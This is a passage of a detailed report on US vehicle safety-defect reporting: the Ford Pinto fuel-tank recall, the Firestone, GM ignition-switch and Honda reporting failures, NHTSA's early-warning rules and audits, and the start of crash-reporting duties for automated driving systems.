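A formal case meant only that NHTSA had enough reports to justify a proper look, not that it believed a defect existed. NHTSA's case reports for early 1977 suggest that by then it needed fairly few. In February it opened a case on engine fires in the Porsche 914, involving some 16,000 cars, after 17 owners complained. In April it opened one on Ford vans after three reports that plastic instrument panels had shattered and left sharp edges. It also had an open case on Honda motorcycles whose gas caps could come off in a crash and let the fuel burn. NHTSA therefore already accepted that a fault could be a defect even if it did harm only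 after a collision.

Three reports among about 192,000 vans is a higher rate than the 1974 petition's seven casualties among 1.3 million Pintos, but nobody had died in the vans. NHTSA may have been stricter in 1974 than in 1977, or it may have left fires after hard collisions to Standard 301, which was not yet finished.

In one of the 1977 cases, NHTSA also learned much more by asking the manufacturer. It had 29 reports of blades breaking off the cooling fans in Ford cars and trucks. When it asked Ford, the company reported that it had received or knew of 185 complaints, 13 of which involved injuries. If NHTSA had made a similar request about Pinto fires in 1974, it might have obtained the crash tests, although it would have had to ask for tests as well as complaints.

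### The crash tests and the 27 deaths

NHTSA arranged crash tests of Pinto sedans, hatchbacks and station wagons from the 1971 to 1976 model years. Lee and Ermann point out that the agency justified the recall with a worst-case test instead of the usual one for Standard 301. The usual test used a moving barrier at 30 mph and a tank partly filled with Stoddard fluid, which doesn't catch fire under test conditions. For the Pinto, NHTSA ran a large, heavy car into the back at 35 mph. Its engineers weighted the car's nose so that it would slide under the Pinto and make as much contact with the tank as possible. They filled the tank with gasoline and turned on the headlights as an ignition source. The higher speed alone gave a striking vehicle of the same weight about 36 percent more energy, since (35/30)² is about 1.36.

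An interviewer later asked an NHTSA engineer why the agency had forced a recall over a test that most small cars of the time would have failed. The engineer replied that having friends who get away with shoplifting doesn't entitle anyone to do the same. This is a fair answer about Ford's guilt, but it doesn't explain why NHTSA pursued only Ford.

The test was harsher than the standard but realistic, since real cars carry gasoline, people drive with the lights on, and a car's nose dips when it brakes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had also used full tanks and lit headlights in 1973. But its Status Report lists leaks from two larger cars as well as the small ones: an AMC Ambassador hit at 37.2 mph and a Plymouth Fury hit at 38.8 mph by a much lighter Volkswagen Beetle. A leak at 35 mph or more was therefore weak evidence that the Pinto was unusual.

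The results at lower speeds are more damaging to Ford. According to the Center for Auto Safety, a 1976 Pinto hit at 30.31 mph lost all its fuel in less than a minute. A full tank holds more than 1,000 ounces of gasoline by weight, and Standard 301 allowed a leak of only an ounce a minute for most of its check. The 1976 model didn't have to meet that limit, but the 1977 model did, and one had already passed NHTSA's test in Phoenix. Tom Grubbs, an engineer at the agency, had been sure it would fail. He told Mother Jones that the only noticeable change from the year before seemed to be a plastic shield in front of the tank. Ford had also changed the filler pipe. The car came from a plant in Ontario, where strict Canadian rules may have encouraged more careful work, so a single pass proves little about Pintos built in the United States. Still, the two results suggest that modest changes made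 a large difference.

*Polishing up the Pinto* notes that the Chevrolet Vega, one of the comparison cars, passed rear-impact fuel-leak tests that the Pinto failed. This is better evidence against the Pinto than the worst-case test alone, because the Vega was its closest American rival. It also somewhat weakens the argument of NHTSA's critics that all small cars were much the same. But the Vega had leaked in the Institute's crash at 39.8 mph, so its advantage did not extend to every speed.

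NHTSA did not at first think the record of actual fires was strong enough to demand a recall. It found 27 deaths between 1970 and mid-1977 in rear-end crashes that led to a fire. It did not say how many of these people would have survived without the fire, or how many of the impacts would have broken even the best fuel system of 1977. The figure therefore probably overstates the deaths a better tank would have prevented, though it may understate all deaths in such crashes, because the national database of fatal crashes covered only the last two and a half years of the period. Lee and Ermann observe that a Pinto transmission problem, which made cars stall in traffic, was also linked to 27 deaths, so the number of deaths alone does not explain why the tank became the famous fault.

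On 8 May 1978 NHTSA's deputy administrator wrote to Ford with an initial finding that the fuel tanks and filler necks of the 1971–76 Pinto had a safety defect. The finding also covered the 1975–76 Mercury Bobcat, a version of the same car, but not station wagons. NHTSA had to hear Ford's side before it could make the finding final, and it scheduled a public hearing for 14 June.

### Ford's defect report

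Ford at first intended to fight the finding. On 9 June, five days before the hearing, it instead announced a recall, saying it wanted to "end public concern" about the cars. Two days later, CBS broadcast a *60 Minutes* program called "Is Your Car Safe?". By announcing the recall, Ford avoided a public argument over its evidence, as manufacturers generally did. NHTSA had held only nine formal hearings of this kind by the summer of 2001.

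Ford still had to file a defect report, because Part 573 had been in force for years. The report is a letter dated 15 June, which NHTSA received on 19 June, according to *Fuel:fuel tank assembly*, a page of recall data. Ford wrote that it was recalling the cars "despite our disagreement" with the agency's finding of an unreasonable risk, and then addressed the required items.

| Item | What Ford wrote |
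|---|---|
| Vehicles | 1971–76 Pinto and 1975–76 Bobcat sedans and hatchbacks |
| Number | An estimated 1.4 million in operation, with final numbers to follow |
| Share potentially affected | 100 percent |
| Description of the defect | Quotations from NHTSA's letter of 8 May |
| Chronology of events behind the determination | "presumably contained in the NHTSA file" |
| Repair | A longer filler pipe, an improved seal and a polyethylene shield |

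Ford could have used the chronology to set out what it knew and when, including the crash tests of 1970, the field reports of burned cars, the fixes that executives turned down in 1971 and the two votes of the recall group. But the rule required the events on which the determination rested, and NHTSA had made the determination. Ford could therefore refer the agency to the agency's own file, and may well have met the letter of the rule by doing so. Ford's report contained almost no information about the defect beyond what NHTSA had already told the company.

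The entry of 100 percent also shows how a design fault differs from the faults of 1970 and 1971. When a batch of parts is bad, the maker can estimate what share of the recalled cars has the problem. Every Pinto in this recall had the same basic layout. Ford disputed only whether the risk was unreasonable, not how the cars were built, so it could list all of them as affected and still deny that they were defective.

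Ford estimated that the recall covered 1.4 million cars, counting both Pintos and Bobcats but only those still in use. The usual figure is 1.5 million. The Center for Auto Safety gives 1.5 million Pintos plus 30,000 Bobcats, and elsewhere mentions 2.2 million vehicles awaiting repair. Other accounts of the May finding give 1.9 million Pintos. Ford built nearly 2.4 million Pintos for those model years, but that total includes station wagons and cars since scrapped.

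Few people outside the agency could have read the report. It was not available on NHTSA's website in 2011, when Ditlow wanted to cite it in a dispute over Jeep fuel tanks.

### Ninety-four days to a repair

Ford announced the recall before dealers had the parts. The main steps took most of the summer:

| Date in 1978 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | NHTSA's initial finding of a defect |
| 9 June | Ford announces the recall |
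| 10 August | Three teenagers die in a Pinto fire in Indiana |
| 22 August | Ford notifies owners, according to NHTSA's data |
| 6 September | Ford begins shipping repair kits for 1971–74 Pintos to dealers |
| 11 September | First date on which owners can arrange repairs |
| Early October | Ford expects to notify owners of 1975–76 cars |

The August date for the owner letters comes from Auto Recalls for Consumers' *1974 Ford Pinto Recall*, which reproduces the agency's data. The Center says Ford mailed them in September. Ford may have sent the letters in batches, which would explain both dates. That data also dates the recall to October 1979, which must be wrong because Ford sent the letters in 1978.

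Ford's letter told owners that NHTSA had found a defect and that Ford was offering free modifications. Ford wrote that the repair would "significantly reduce" the chance that a low- to moderate-speed collision would pull out the filler pipe or puncture the front of the tank, but would not make their cars equal to the 1977 and later models in meeting the federal standard. Repaired cars were therefore still less protected than those later Pintos.

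The repair took less than an hour. Ford's bulletin to dealers, in the file Ditlow sent, listed some versions of the kit at $23.78. At that price, kits for 1.4 million cars would come to about $33 million before labor, though Ford's own cost was presumably lower. Adding the shield alone at the factory in 1971 would have cost an estimated 22 cents per car. Many of the older cars had changed hands or moved, so Ford used state registration records and zip codes, as well as its own invoices, to draw up lists for dealers. It told dealers to follow up on the lists and to repair any eligible car whose owner turned up without a letter.

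Between the recall announcement and the arrival of the parts, six people died in Pinto fires after rear impacts, according to the Center for Auto Safety. Three of them were teenage girls of the Ulrich family of Osceola, Indiana, whose 1973 Pinto was struck by a Chevrolet van on 10 August. The driver had stopped on the road to retrieve a gas cap she had left on top of the car. The crash came 62 days after the announcement and 12 days before the date in NHTSA's data for the owner letters. The family's own notice came only in 1979. An earlier letter could have warned the family directly, although no dealer yet had the kit to repair the car.

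### The trials

The jury in the Grimshaw trial heard evidence about Ford's crash tests, which later appeared in a published opinion. In February 1978 the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages and about $3.5 million in compensation to Grimshaw and the family of Lily Gray, the driver, who died. According to the Center for Auto Safety, the jurors wanted to take more than the $124 million in profit that Ford had made on the Pinto. The judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million.

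The trial did not settle the speed of the impact. The Center gives 28 mph, while other estimates run from 30 to 50 mph. At 28 mph a shielded tank might well have stayed intact, but at 50 mph most cars of the time would probably have leaked fuel. The filler pipe did not break in the crash, so the case concerned only the punctured tank.

Ford faced about 117 lawsuits over rear-end Pinto accidents, and after Grimshaw it chose to settle related cases. As Dowie had noted in Mother Jones, settling reduces publicity as well as legal fees. Lawsuits had exposed the crash tests, but they became a less dependable way for the public to learn new facts once Ford began settling.

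In Indiana, a grand jury indicted Ford for reckless homicide over the deaths of the three girls. No American corporation had faced homicide charges over a defective product before. The maximum fine was $30,000, but Ford spent about $1 million on its defense. The prosecution had a budget of about $20,000. Richard Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, wrote that Ford got the trial moved some fifty miles, from Elkhart to the small town of Winamac, by arguing that local prejudice would prevent a fair hearing.

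The charge was narrower than the publicity suggested. The jury had to decide whether Ford was guilty of failing to warn owners, or to offer a repair, before the day of the crash. Of the Pinto cases, this was about the closest to a trial over late disclosure. Ford's lawyers also defended the car's design, partly because they expected jurors to judge it anyway. They showed films in which Chevrolet vans hit a Vega, an Impala, a Gremlin, a Dodge Colt and a Toyota Corolla and did damage similar to that in the Ulrich crash. The judge excluded NHTSA's crash tests. The jury acquitted Ford on 13 March 1980. Because the jurors saw Ford's tests but not the government's, the acquittal is weak evidence that the Pinto was safe. It also does not show that Ford warned owners as soon as it could have, because the prosecution had to meet the criminal standard of proof, which is much higher than the civil one.

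### Was the Pinto worse than other small cars?

Schwartz used NHTSA's crash database and vehicle registrations to compare death rates by model. *Polishing up the Pinto* reports the results and other figures he collected.

| Measure, per million cars in use | Pinto | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in all accidents, 1975 | About 299 | 327 for subcompacts |
| Deaths in all accidents, 1976 | About 322 | 338 for subcompacts |
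| Fatal accidents with any fire, per year | 7.0 | 7.3 for small cars; 6.8 for all vehicles |
| Deaths in rear-end crashes with fire, per year, 1975–80 | 2.74 | 2.24 for other small cars |

The Pinto was slightly safer overall than the average subcompact, and much safer than the Volkswagen Beetle or the Datsun 1200/210. Its record in fatal accidents with fire was equal to the Vega's, better than Volkswagen's and Datsun's, and worse than Toyota's and the Dodge Colt's. Schwartz therefore disagreed that the car was a firetrap.

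However, these broad comparisons are a poor test of the fuel tank, because rear-end crashes with fire accounted for less than 1 percent of deaths in Pintos. Even if the tank had doubled the number of such deaths, the overall death rate would barely have changed, and good brakes or cautious owners could easily have hidden the effect.

The relevant figures are in the last row of the table and come from an analysis by Ford. (The source gives the rate per million miles, which must be a slip for million cars, since it would otherwise mean tens of thousands of deaths a year.) The Pinto's rate was 22 percent above that of its competitors, or about one extra death a year among two million cars. Schwartz warned against reading too much into this. The Pinto looked worse because the comparison group included the Beetle, which had its engine, rather than its fuel tank, in the back. But the Pinto figures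 also included cars from 1977 onward with the improved fuel system and some older cars that dealers had repaired under the recall, which made it look better. The small number of deaths adds further uncertainty. The figures support, at most, the conclusion that the early Pinto was probably somewhat worse than its class in this one kind of crash.

Ford's defenders have a reasonable complaint about how NHTSA reached its finding. Lee and Ermann argue that the agency was under pressure from safety advocates and a worried public, while the courts and the White House were limiting its ability to deal with safety problems across the industry. The legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst criticize NHTSA more generally for relying on recalls instead of setting standards. A standard applies to every maker and specifies in advance what cars must withstand. In the Pinto case, NHTSA proposed a rear-impact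 standard in January 1969 but took nearly eight years to put one into force. It then faulted Ford's older cars using a test that no maker had known about.

The Grimshaw appeal court and safety advocates compared the Pinto with the car Ford could have built, rather than with competing cars. The textbook chapter *1978* reports Copp's testimony that fixes were feasible "at nominal cost". Schwartz himself supported the finding that Ford was liable to Grimshaw, although he thought the punitive damages hard to justify. Defining a defect as an unreasonable risk allows the advocates' argument, since a risk that a cheap part would remove is hard to call reasonable.

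The arithmetic favors the advocates. At 22 cents each, shields for the nearly 2.4 million Pintos of the 1971 to 1976 model years would have cost about $520,000. NHTSA and Ford then valued a life at $200,000, so the shields would have justified their cost by preventing three deaths. At Mother Jones's figure of a dollar each, they would have had to prevent twelve. A shield would not have kept the filler pipe in place, and some of the 27 people in NHTSA's count would have died in any car. But even without counting burn injuries, the 22-cent plastic shields needed to prevent only three deaths in seven years, and Ford did fit them once a federal standard required the car to pass a rear-impact test.

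## Firestone tires and the early-warning reports required since 2000

When the tire maker Firestone recalled millions of tires in August 2000, it had to report a defect only once it had decided that one existed, the same rule Ford had faced in the 1970s. The tires had been failing for years, and injury lawyers, an insurer, Firestone's own claims staff and a Ford dealer abroad had all noticed before NHTSA opened an inquiry. Congress responded by requiring early-warning reports of raw data. Manufacturers have filed these reports since 2003, but the General Motors and Honda cases show two different ways such reporting can fail.

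### How the tire failures stayed out of sight

The tires, sold as the ATX, ATX II and Wilderness AT, went mainly onto the Ford Explorer, a sport utility vehicle launched in 1990. Their tread could peel off at high speed, and when it did, the driver often lost control. One count is 238 deaths and about 500 injuries in the United States, and another is 271 deaths. All but 13 of the 271 deaths came after 1996, the year Arizona's state government warned Firestone.

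| Date | Event | Who then knew |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Arizona's government tells Firestone that treads are separating in the heat | Arizona, Firestone |
| 1996 | Injury lawyers learn of crashes and deaths | The lawyers and their clients |
| 1997 | Injury claims rise in Firestone's internal records | Firestone |
| From 1997 | A Ford dealer sees high failure rates in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait | The dealer |
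| From July 1998 | A State Farm researcher, Samuel Boyden, finds 21 crashes and sends them to NHTSA | State Farm, NHTSA |
| 1999 | Boyden sends 30 more cases | State Farm, NHTSA |
| 1998 to spring 2000 | Ford replaces tires in Venezuela, where 46 people had died, and later in the Middle East, Malaysia and Thailand | Ford, Firestone |
| 7 February 2000 | The Houston television station KHOU links the tires to 30 deaths | The public |
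| 6 March 2000 | NHTSA begins a preliminary inquiry, which becomes a formal investigation on 2 May | |
| 9 August 2000 | Firestone announces the American recall | |

Firestone had the fullest evidence because it received the warranty and injury claims. It blamed the failures on customers who neglected their tires or drove them too hard. In Arizona, its engineers concluded that the state had used ordinary passenger tires off-road and under heavy loads, and the company supplied a heavier-duty type. A maker that sincerely blames its customers will not believe it has a defect to report, however many claims it receives. American law also did not yet require Ford or Firestone to tell NHTSA about a safety campaign in another country.

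NHTSA had less excuse for not opening a case in 1998, when a large insurer reported 21 crashes. In 1977 it had opened one on Ford vans after three reports of broken instrument panels. The inaction in 1998 was partly because few complaints about the tires were reaching the agency's telephone hotline. Injury lawyers and their clients had almost stopped using it, because an investigation that found no defect could have damaged their lawsuits. Lawyers' reports of Pinto fires had formed the basis of the first recall petition in 1974, but this time the lawyers withheld their evidence. A regulator that relies on voluntary reports may therefore receive few from the people with the most evidence.

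### What makers have had to send since 2003

The Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act became law on 1 November 2000, twelve weeks after the recall. NHTSA issued the rule, Part 579 of the federal transportation regulations, in July 2002. The full quarterly report is mainly for large companies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Early Warning Information* sets the threshold at 5,000 vehicles a year for light vehicles, 500 for emergency vehicles and 100 for buses. NHTSA's guide for makers, *Early Warning Reporting*, shows that even the smallest must report claims about deaths. About 273 companies submit information under Part 579 each year, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2025).

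Part 579 created several reports with different triggers. The table sets them beside the older defect report under Part 573, which still applies.

| Report | What starts the duty | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| Defect report | The maker or NHTSA decides that a safety defect exists | Five working days later |
| Each death or injury | The maker receives a claim or notice that blames a possible defect | 60 days after the quarter ends |
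| Numbers of property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports | The quarter ends | 60 days later |
| Copies of field reports, except those from dealers, about listed parts, fires or rollovers | The quarter ends | 15 days after the quarterly report |
| Recall or safety campaign abroad | The maker decides to carry it out | Five days later |
| Bulletins and other messages to dealers or owners about any defect | The maker issues them | Five working days after the month ends |

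The foreign-campaign rule, which NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting Regulations* summarizes, still depends on a maker's decision to act, such as by replacing tires in Venezuela. A company has to make that decision before it replaces any tires, but it can go on replacing them for years without deciding that they are defective. Had the rule existed in the late 1990s, NHTSA would have heard of Ford's campaigns abroad within days of each one.

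The quarterly reports are much slower. NHTSA originally wanted them 30 days after the quarter ended but extended the deadline to 60 days in 2004. A claim that arrives on the first day of a quarter may not reach the agency for five months, and the claim may come long after the crash. Eric Hein, who had petitioned NHTSA over cars that slide under semitrailers, complained that makers had reported two such crashes nearly three years late. NHTSA replied that the deadline runs from the claim, not the crash. In another case Hein raised, the family sued about 27 months after the crash.

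Hein's complaint also shows how much the rule leaves out. Of the 43 fatal crashes he listed, NHTSA found only one that the trailer maker probably should have reported. For 25 of the others, the available information did not identify the trailer well enough. In the remaining 17, either the trailer was past the age limit of roughly ten model years or there was no evidence that anyone had sent the maker a claim. The rule does not require a maker to report a death if no one has sent it a claim or notice. It also does not require a maker to report its own crash tests, because none of the quarterly categories covers testing.

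The public can search NHTSA's death and injury reports online, but the agency treats warranty data and field reports as confidential business information. This is a loss to the public because field reports can contain a technician's account of what broke and why. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, describes field reports from sources other than dealers as the most important early-warning data.

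From the end of 2012, a maker that failed to report faced a fine of up to $7,000 a day, with a ceiling of $35 million for a related series of violations. That ceiling was nearly ninety times the $400,000 ceiling of 1966, not adjusted for inflation, but once a maker reached it, further failures to report in the same series still added nothing to the fine. Congress has since raised both the daily limit and the ceiling.

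### The General Motors ignition switch

On 7 February 2014 General Motors (GM) told NHTSA that it was recalling certain Chevrolet Cobalts and Pontiac G5s. The ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position if the driver's knee brushed the key ring or the car hit a bump. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the air bags could fail to inflate in a crash. GM went on to recall 8.7 million vehicles in the United States. By June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

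The early-warning system had been running for almost the whole of this period. DOT OIG found that from 2003 through 2013, GM submitted about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the models it later recalled. About 90 of the death and injury reports mentioned at least one death. Most reports had nothing to do with the switch, since any popular car produces claims. But some described the fault exactly, and GM had filed them under different headings.

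| Document | What it described | GM's category |
|---|---|---|
| Field report, March 2005 | A GM employee's Cobalt stalled on a highway when a knee hit the key holder | Engine and engine cooling |
| Dealer bulletin, in NHTSA's database from February 2007 | The key turning by accident and the electrical systems cutting out | Steering |
| Field report, May 2007 | A GM employee's Pontiac Solstice switched off several times in the same way | Electrical |
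| Report of a fatal Cobalt crash | A police file that blamed the switch for the air bags' failure to open | None of the listed systems |

NHTSA gave manufacturers 24 categories for classifying problems in vehicles that may have more than 15,000 parts, and its staff declined to advise on which to choose. Clerks acting in good faith could easily have put the same problem in different categories. NHTSA's own contractors took a 2003 complaint about a Saturn Ion that shut off at 65 mph and filed it partly under headlight switches. Anyone who counted reports by category would have seen a few scattered problems with engines, steering and wiring.

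The police file on the fatal crash should have overcome this. A Wisconsin state trooper had noticed that the ignition switch was in the "accessory" position, searched NHTSA's public website, and found five complaints of Cobalts turning off while moving. The trooper concluded that the key had probably turned and disabled the air bags. GM gave NHTSA the file in June 2007. Two NHTSA staff members reviewed it, but neither recorded the trooper's conclusion. One saw the switch position in the car's crash data but blamed the air bags' failure on the delay between the first and last impacts.

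### Two decisions not to investigate

In September 2007 an NHTSA screener, whose job was to look for patterns in complaints, proposed an investigation of the Cobalt and Ion. The proposal cited 29 crashes, 11 injuries and 4 deaths in which the front air bags had not opened. An early-warning analyst had flagged the same trend in March. A panel turned the proposal down in November without recording why. Staff later told DOT OIG that the panel thought the air bags had not opened because the drivers wore no seat belts and the cars had left the road. NHTSA's air bag investigator also said that the complaint rate was about the same as for similar cars.

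Ford's recall group had reasoned similarly in the 1970s, when it decided that the Pinto was only slightly worse than its rivals. The comparison was weak in both cases, because the question was whether a particular part made the car fail in an avoidable way. A defect could easily go unnoticed when the overall rate of air bag complaints was normal.

NHTSA's head of enforcement, who had missed the meeting, wrote that the deaths made this a case "to jump on". The defects office then asked a screener to watch for further crashes, but the screener left in 2008 and nobody took over. In 2010 another screener considered reviving the proposal after new complaints, but dropped the idea when the air bag investigator found that the rate of complaints was falling.

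In 2011 NHTSA had another chance to catch the defect, when staff used early-warning data to compare 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems. The 2005–10 Cobalt ranked fifteenth in consumer complaints, but fourth in reports of deaths and second in reports of injuries. NHTSA still did not open an investigation. These rankings are the best evidence from the GM case for collecting makers' data, since the complaints that NHTSA preferred to use made the problem look much less serious. From 2012 GM sent most of its documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's screening software could not read. The agency received 13 field reports on Cobalt air bags that may have involved the ignition switch and reviewed one of them before the recall.

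GM had far more reason than NHTSA to understand the fault. A GM employee had described it in March 2005, almost nine years before the recall. That June, a Cobalt owner wrote to GM that this was "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one" and sent NHTSA a copy. GM issued its bulletin about keys turning by accident in October 2006. The company treated stalling mainly as a nuisance for customers, and the defect-report rule gave it a strong reason to do so, because calling the fault a safety defect would have started the five-day reporting period.

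GM paid NHTSA a civil penalty of $35 million, the legal maximum, in May 2014 for reporting the defect late. That was a trivial sum for a company of GM's size. In September 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million, more than 25 times as much, to settle a federal criminal case. The criminal law therefore probably did more than the reporting law to make delay expensive.

### The claims Honda left out

Honda's failure came one step earlier, because most of the data never reached NHTSA. Between July 2003 and June 2014, the company failed to report 1,729 claims or notices of death or injury. It reported 1,114 in the same period, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*, so NHTSA received only about 39 percent of the cases it was due.

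In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement both sides signed in December 2014, Honda gave three causes for omissions from its reports. Staff had not entered the date on which some claims arrived, so the software skipped them. Coding errors removed others. Honda had also read the word "notice" too narrowly and left out certain documents from third parties. Separately, since reporting began, it had omitted whole classes of warranty claims, such as those for repairs it paid for as a goodwill gesture.

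None of this proves that Honda meant to hide deaths. But errors that leave out bad news are less likely to bother a company than errors that add it, and these lasted eleven years. Nawaguna (2015), in *Honda will pay $70 million in fines for not reporting car deaths*, wrote that eight of the omitted cases involved ruptured air bags made by Takata, whose inflators could explode and spray metal at the driver. By January 2023 these inflators had killed 24 people in the United States and injured more than 400. Eight more reports might not have revealed the danger much sooner, especially if NHTSA had only added them to a total. But exploding air bags are unusual enough that someone who read several of the reports would probably have asked questions.

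Two NHTSA employees telephoned Honda in late 2011 or early 2012, after noticing that the company's early-warning data did not match the deaths and injuries it had linked to an air bag recall. DOT OIG, which does not name Honda in its account of these events, found that the company never fully explained the mismatch and that NHTSA took no enforcement action until the company reported its own omissions in October 2014.

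Honda paid $70 million, which the U.S. Department of Transportation pointed out was twice the $35 million ceiling. The ceiling applied twice because NHTSA had treated the deaths and injuries as one series of violations and the warranty claims and related data as another. If each missing death or injury report had counted separately at $7,000 a day, Honda would have reached the ceiling for that series in three days. The settlement also required staff training, written procedures and two outside audits with public results. These requirements may have mattered more for future reporting than the money, since NHTSA had no audits of its own.

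### An honor system with four analysts

The law allows NHTSA to inspect a maker's records to check whether its early-warning reports are complete, but up to 2015 the agency had never done so. The head of its defects office told DOT OIG that the agency relied on an "honor system". NHTSA could also ask for the documents behind a maker's totals, but such requests fell from an average of 23 a year in 2006–09 to 4 a year in 2010–14. One large maker of recreational vehicles sent no death or injury data for about ten years. NHTSA discovered the missing data in November 2004 and opened an investigation in September 2014.

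Makers could also weaken a report by their choice of words. NHTSA staff said some companies avoided "fire" in field reports and wrote phrases such as "strange odor" instead, which kept the incident out of the fire category. Ford's lawyers had similarly avoided the word "problem" in the 1970s.

In 2015 only four people handled the early-warning data that did arrive, and those who interpreted the statistical tests said they had no training in statistics. The tests had no baseline for what the numbers would look like if no car had a defect, so the office could not tell a real signal from chance. One test gave different results when staff ran it twice, though its developer said the same data in the same order should always give the same answer. NHTSA's reply to the audit listed 28 screeners, analysts and investigators, who had received about 1.6 million records over ten years, or some 58,000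 each.

The office therefore relied mainly on complaints from car owners. It received nearly 78,000 in 2014. One employee spent roughly half their time reading them all, about 330 each working day, and passed about a tenth to eight screeners. Four of the screeners said they were less likely to use early-warning data because it arrived late, and two said it added little detail. The audit does not give the number of investigations that began from early-warning data, but these answers suggest that it was small.

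Staff also disagreed about how much evidence an investigation needed. NHTSA's lawyers said that the agency could force a recall by showing that a fault was severe and either frequent or traceable to a known cause. The head of the screeners wanted severity, frequency and a known cause before proposing an investigation. That was stricter than the test in Ford's recall office, which had required only frequency or a traceable cause. The lawyers also said that the agency could demand information from a maker before opening a case, but three screeners did not know this and were trying to prove causes without company files that might have helped.

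### More staff, then fewer

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the 2015 recommendations and says the last of them closed in October 2024. In the meantime, the inspector general reviewed the agency again. DOT OIG's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) covered a sample of investigations from 2018, 2019 and 2021.

| Measure | Target | 2018–19 sample | 2021 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
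| Investigations that missed their target | None | 26 of 27 | 7 of 8 |
| Average days open, preliminary evaluation | 120 | 617 | 296 |
| Average days open, engineering analysis | 365 | 1,001 | 307 (one case) |
| Average days open, petition from the public | 120 | 339 | 175 (one case) |

The later averages are better so far, but they will rise because half of the 2021 cases were still open when the auditors counted. The auditors also examined ten high-priority issues that had not yet become investigations. More than eight months after the auditors' first check, NHTSA was still reviewing five of them, and the average age of the ten was 771 days. One petitioner waited 695 days (about 23 months) for a refusal, well short of the forty months that the 1974 Pinto petition spent at the agency.

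Adding money and staff did not obviously solve the problem. The defects office's main divisions grew from 54 staff in 2016 to 88 in 2021, yet it opened about 17 preliminary evaluations a year from 2018, compared with 18 a year before that. NHTSA reasonably responds that many makers now recall a vehicle after an informal talk, before any formal case. In 2019 it oversaw 966 recalls and opened only 88 investigations. But relying on informal talks can delay action. In one case the office held off because it expected a maker to act, and found four months later that the maker had done nothing and could not remember the conversation.

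NHTSA's total staff has since fallen 30 percent, from 790 in 2024 to a reported 554 in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). The report does not give the number who worked on defects. Mondaq's *Driving Into 2026*, an article for lawyers, notes that NHTSA still opened or upgraded more than 30 investigations after January 2025. It is harder to know how quickly the agency will finish them. DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists no audit of NHTSA between October 2025 and March 2026.

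The reporting rule has hardly changed. In February 2025 NHTSA asked to keep collecting the data "without change" for three more years. An association of mutual insurers supported the request but suggested that the agency consult insurers on how to improve the reports. This was sensible advice, given what State Farm had found in 1998.

### What the raw data added

The early-warning rule shifted some power away from makers. In 1974 NHTSA had only the seven casualties in the Pinto petition as evidence. In 2007 its own staff compiled 29 crashes in GM cars, supported by data that GM had to supply whether or not it thought the cars were defective. The agency could have opened a case more than six years before the recall. The reports also take makers little time. NHTSA estimates that all Part 579 reports together take 51,327 hours a year, or about 188 hours per company.

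The early-warning rule shifted the difficult job of deciding whether reports pointed to a defect from the maker to the regulator, without giving the regulator enough staff to do it. Totals were the least useful part of the reports because nobody applied the underlying categories consistently. The documents that explained the GM fault were individual accounts by a trooper, a car owner and two GM employees, and they helped only if somebody read them side by side. A better rule would probably require fewer totals and more full descriptions, with auditors checking that makers had not left any out.

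Even a complete set of claims shows only what has gone wrong on the road, not what engineers saw in a test or what managers said at a meeting. Congress tried to obtain some of that information through the Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act of 2015, which lets NHTSA pay employees and contractors of vehicle makers, suppliers and dealers who report violations. An award can be 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected if these exceed $1 million. In November 2021 the agency made its first award, of more than $24 million, to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that Hyundai and Kia were too slow to recall cars with faulty engines.

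## Crash reports and software recalls for self-driving cars

NHTSA counts automated driving and driver-assistance systems, including their code, as "motor vehicle equipment" under American defect law. Their makers must therefore file the same defect and early-warning reports, and carry out the same recalls, as makers of fuel tanks or tires. Since 2021, many makers of these driving systems have also had to report individual crashes within days. Self-driving cars are thus an AI product already in public use to which American defect law applies in full.

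### A duty that starts with a crash

NHTSA created the newer duty to report crashes on 29 June 2021 with Standing General Order 2021-01. According to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), NHTSA served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, robotics firms and ride-hailing services. The agency could already require any person to file reports, so it needed no new statute or regulation. Only companies that NHTSA names have to report, and by May 2026 there were 106 of them.

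The order covers two groups of systems. *Driver assistance* means Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, where the car steers and controls its speed but a human must keep watching the road. Tesla's Autopilot is an example. *Automated driving* means Levels 3 to 5, where the system does all the driving, at least under some conditions. Waymo's driverless taxis are at Level 4.

A crash is any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. It counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the impact, so a company cannot leave out a crash because the software handed control back to the driver at the last moment. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current deadlines for reporting crashes on public roads.

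| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag opening, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Five calendar days | Five calendar days |
| A vehicle towed away | Five calendar days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
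| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

The five days start when the company receives "notice" of the crash from any source, including a customer, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must report the crash even if it has not verified the account or disagrees with it, so it cannot avoid reporting by deciding that its product has no defect, as Ford did with the Pinto. A company that files a late, incomplete or false report can be fined up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order does not cover crashes on private test tracks, so it would not cover a modern version of Ford's rear-impact tests.

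NHTSA has amended the order three times, and has mostly loosened it.

| Version | Date | Main provisions or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Issued 29 June 2021 | Serious crashes due within one day |
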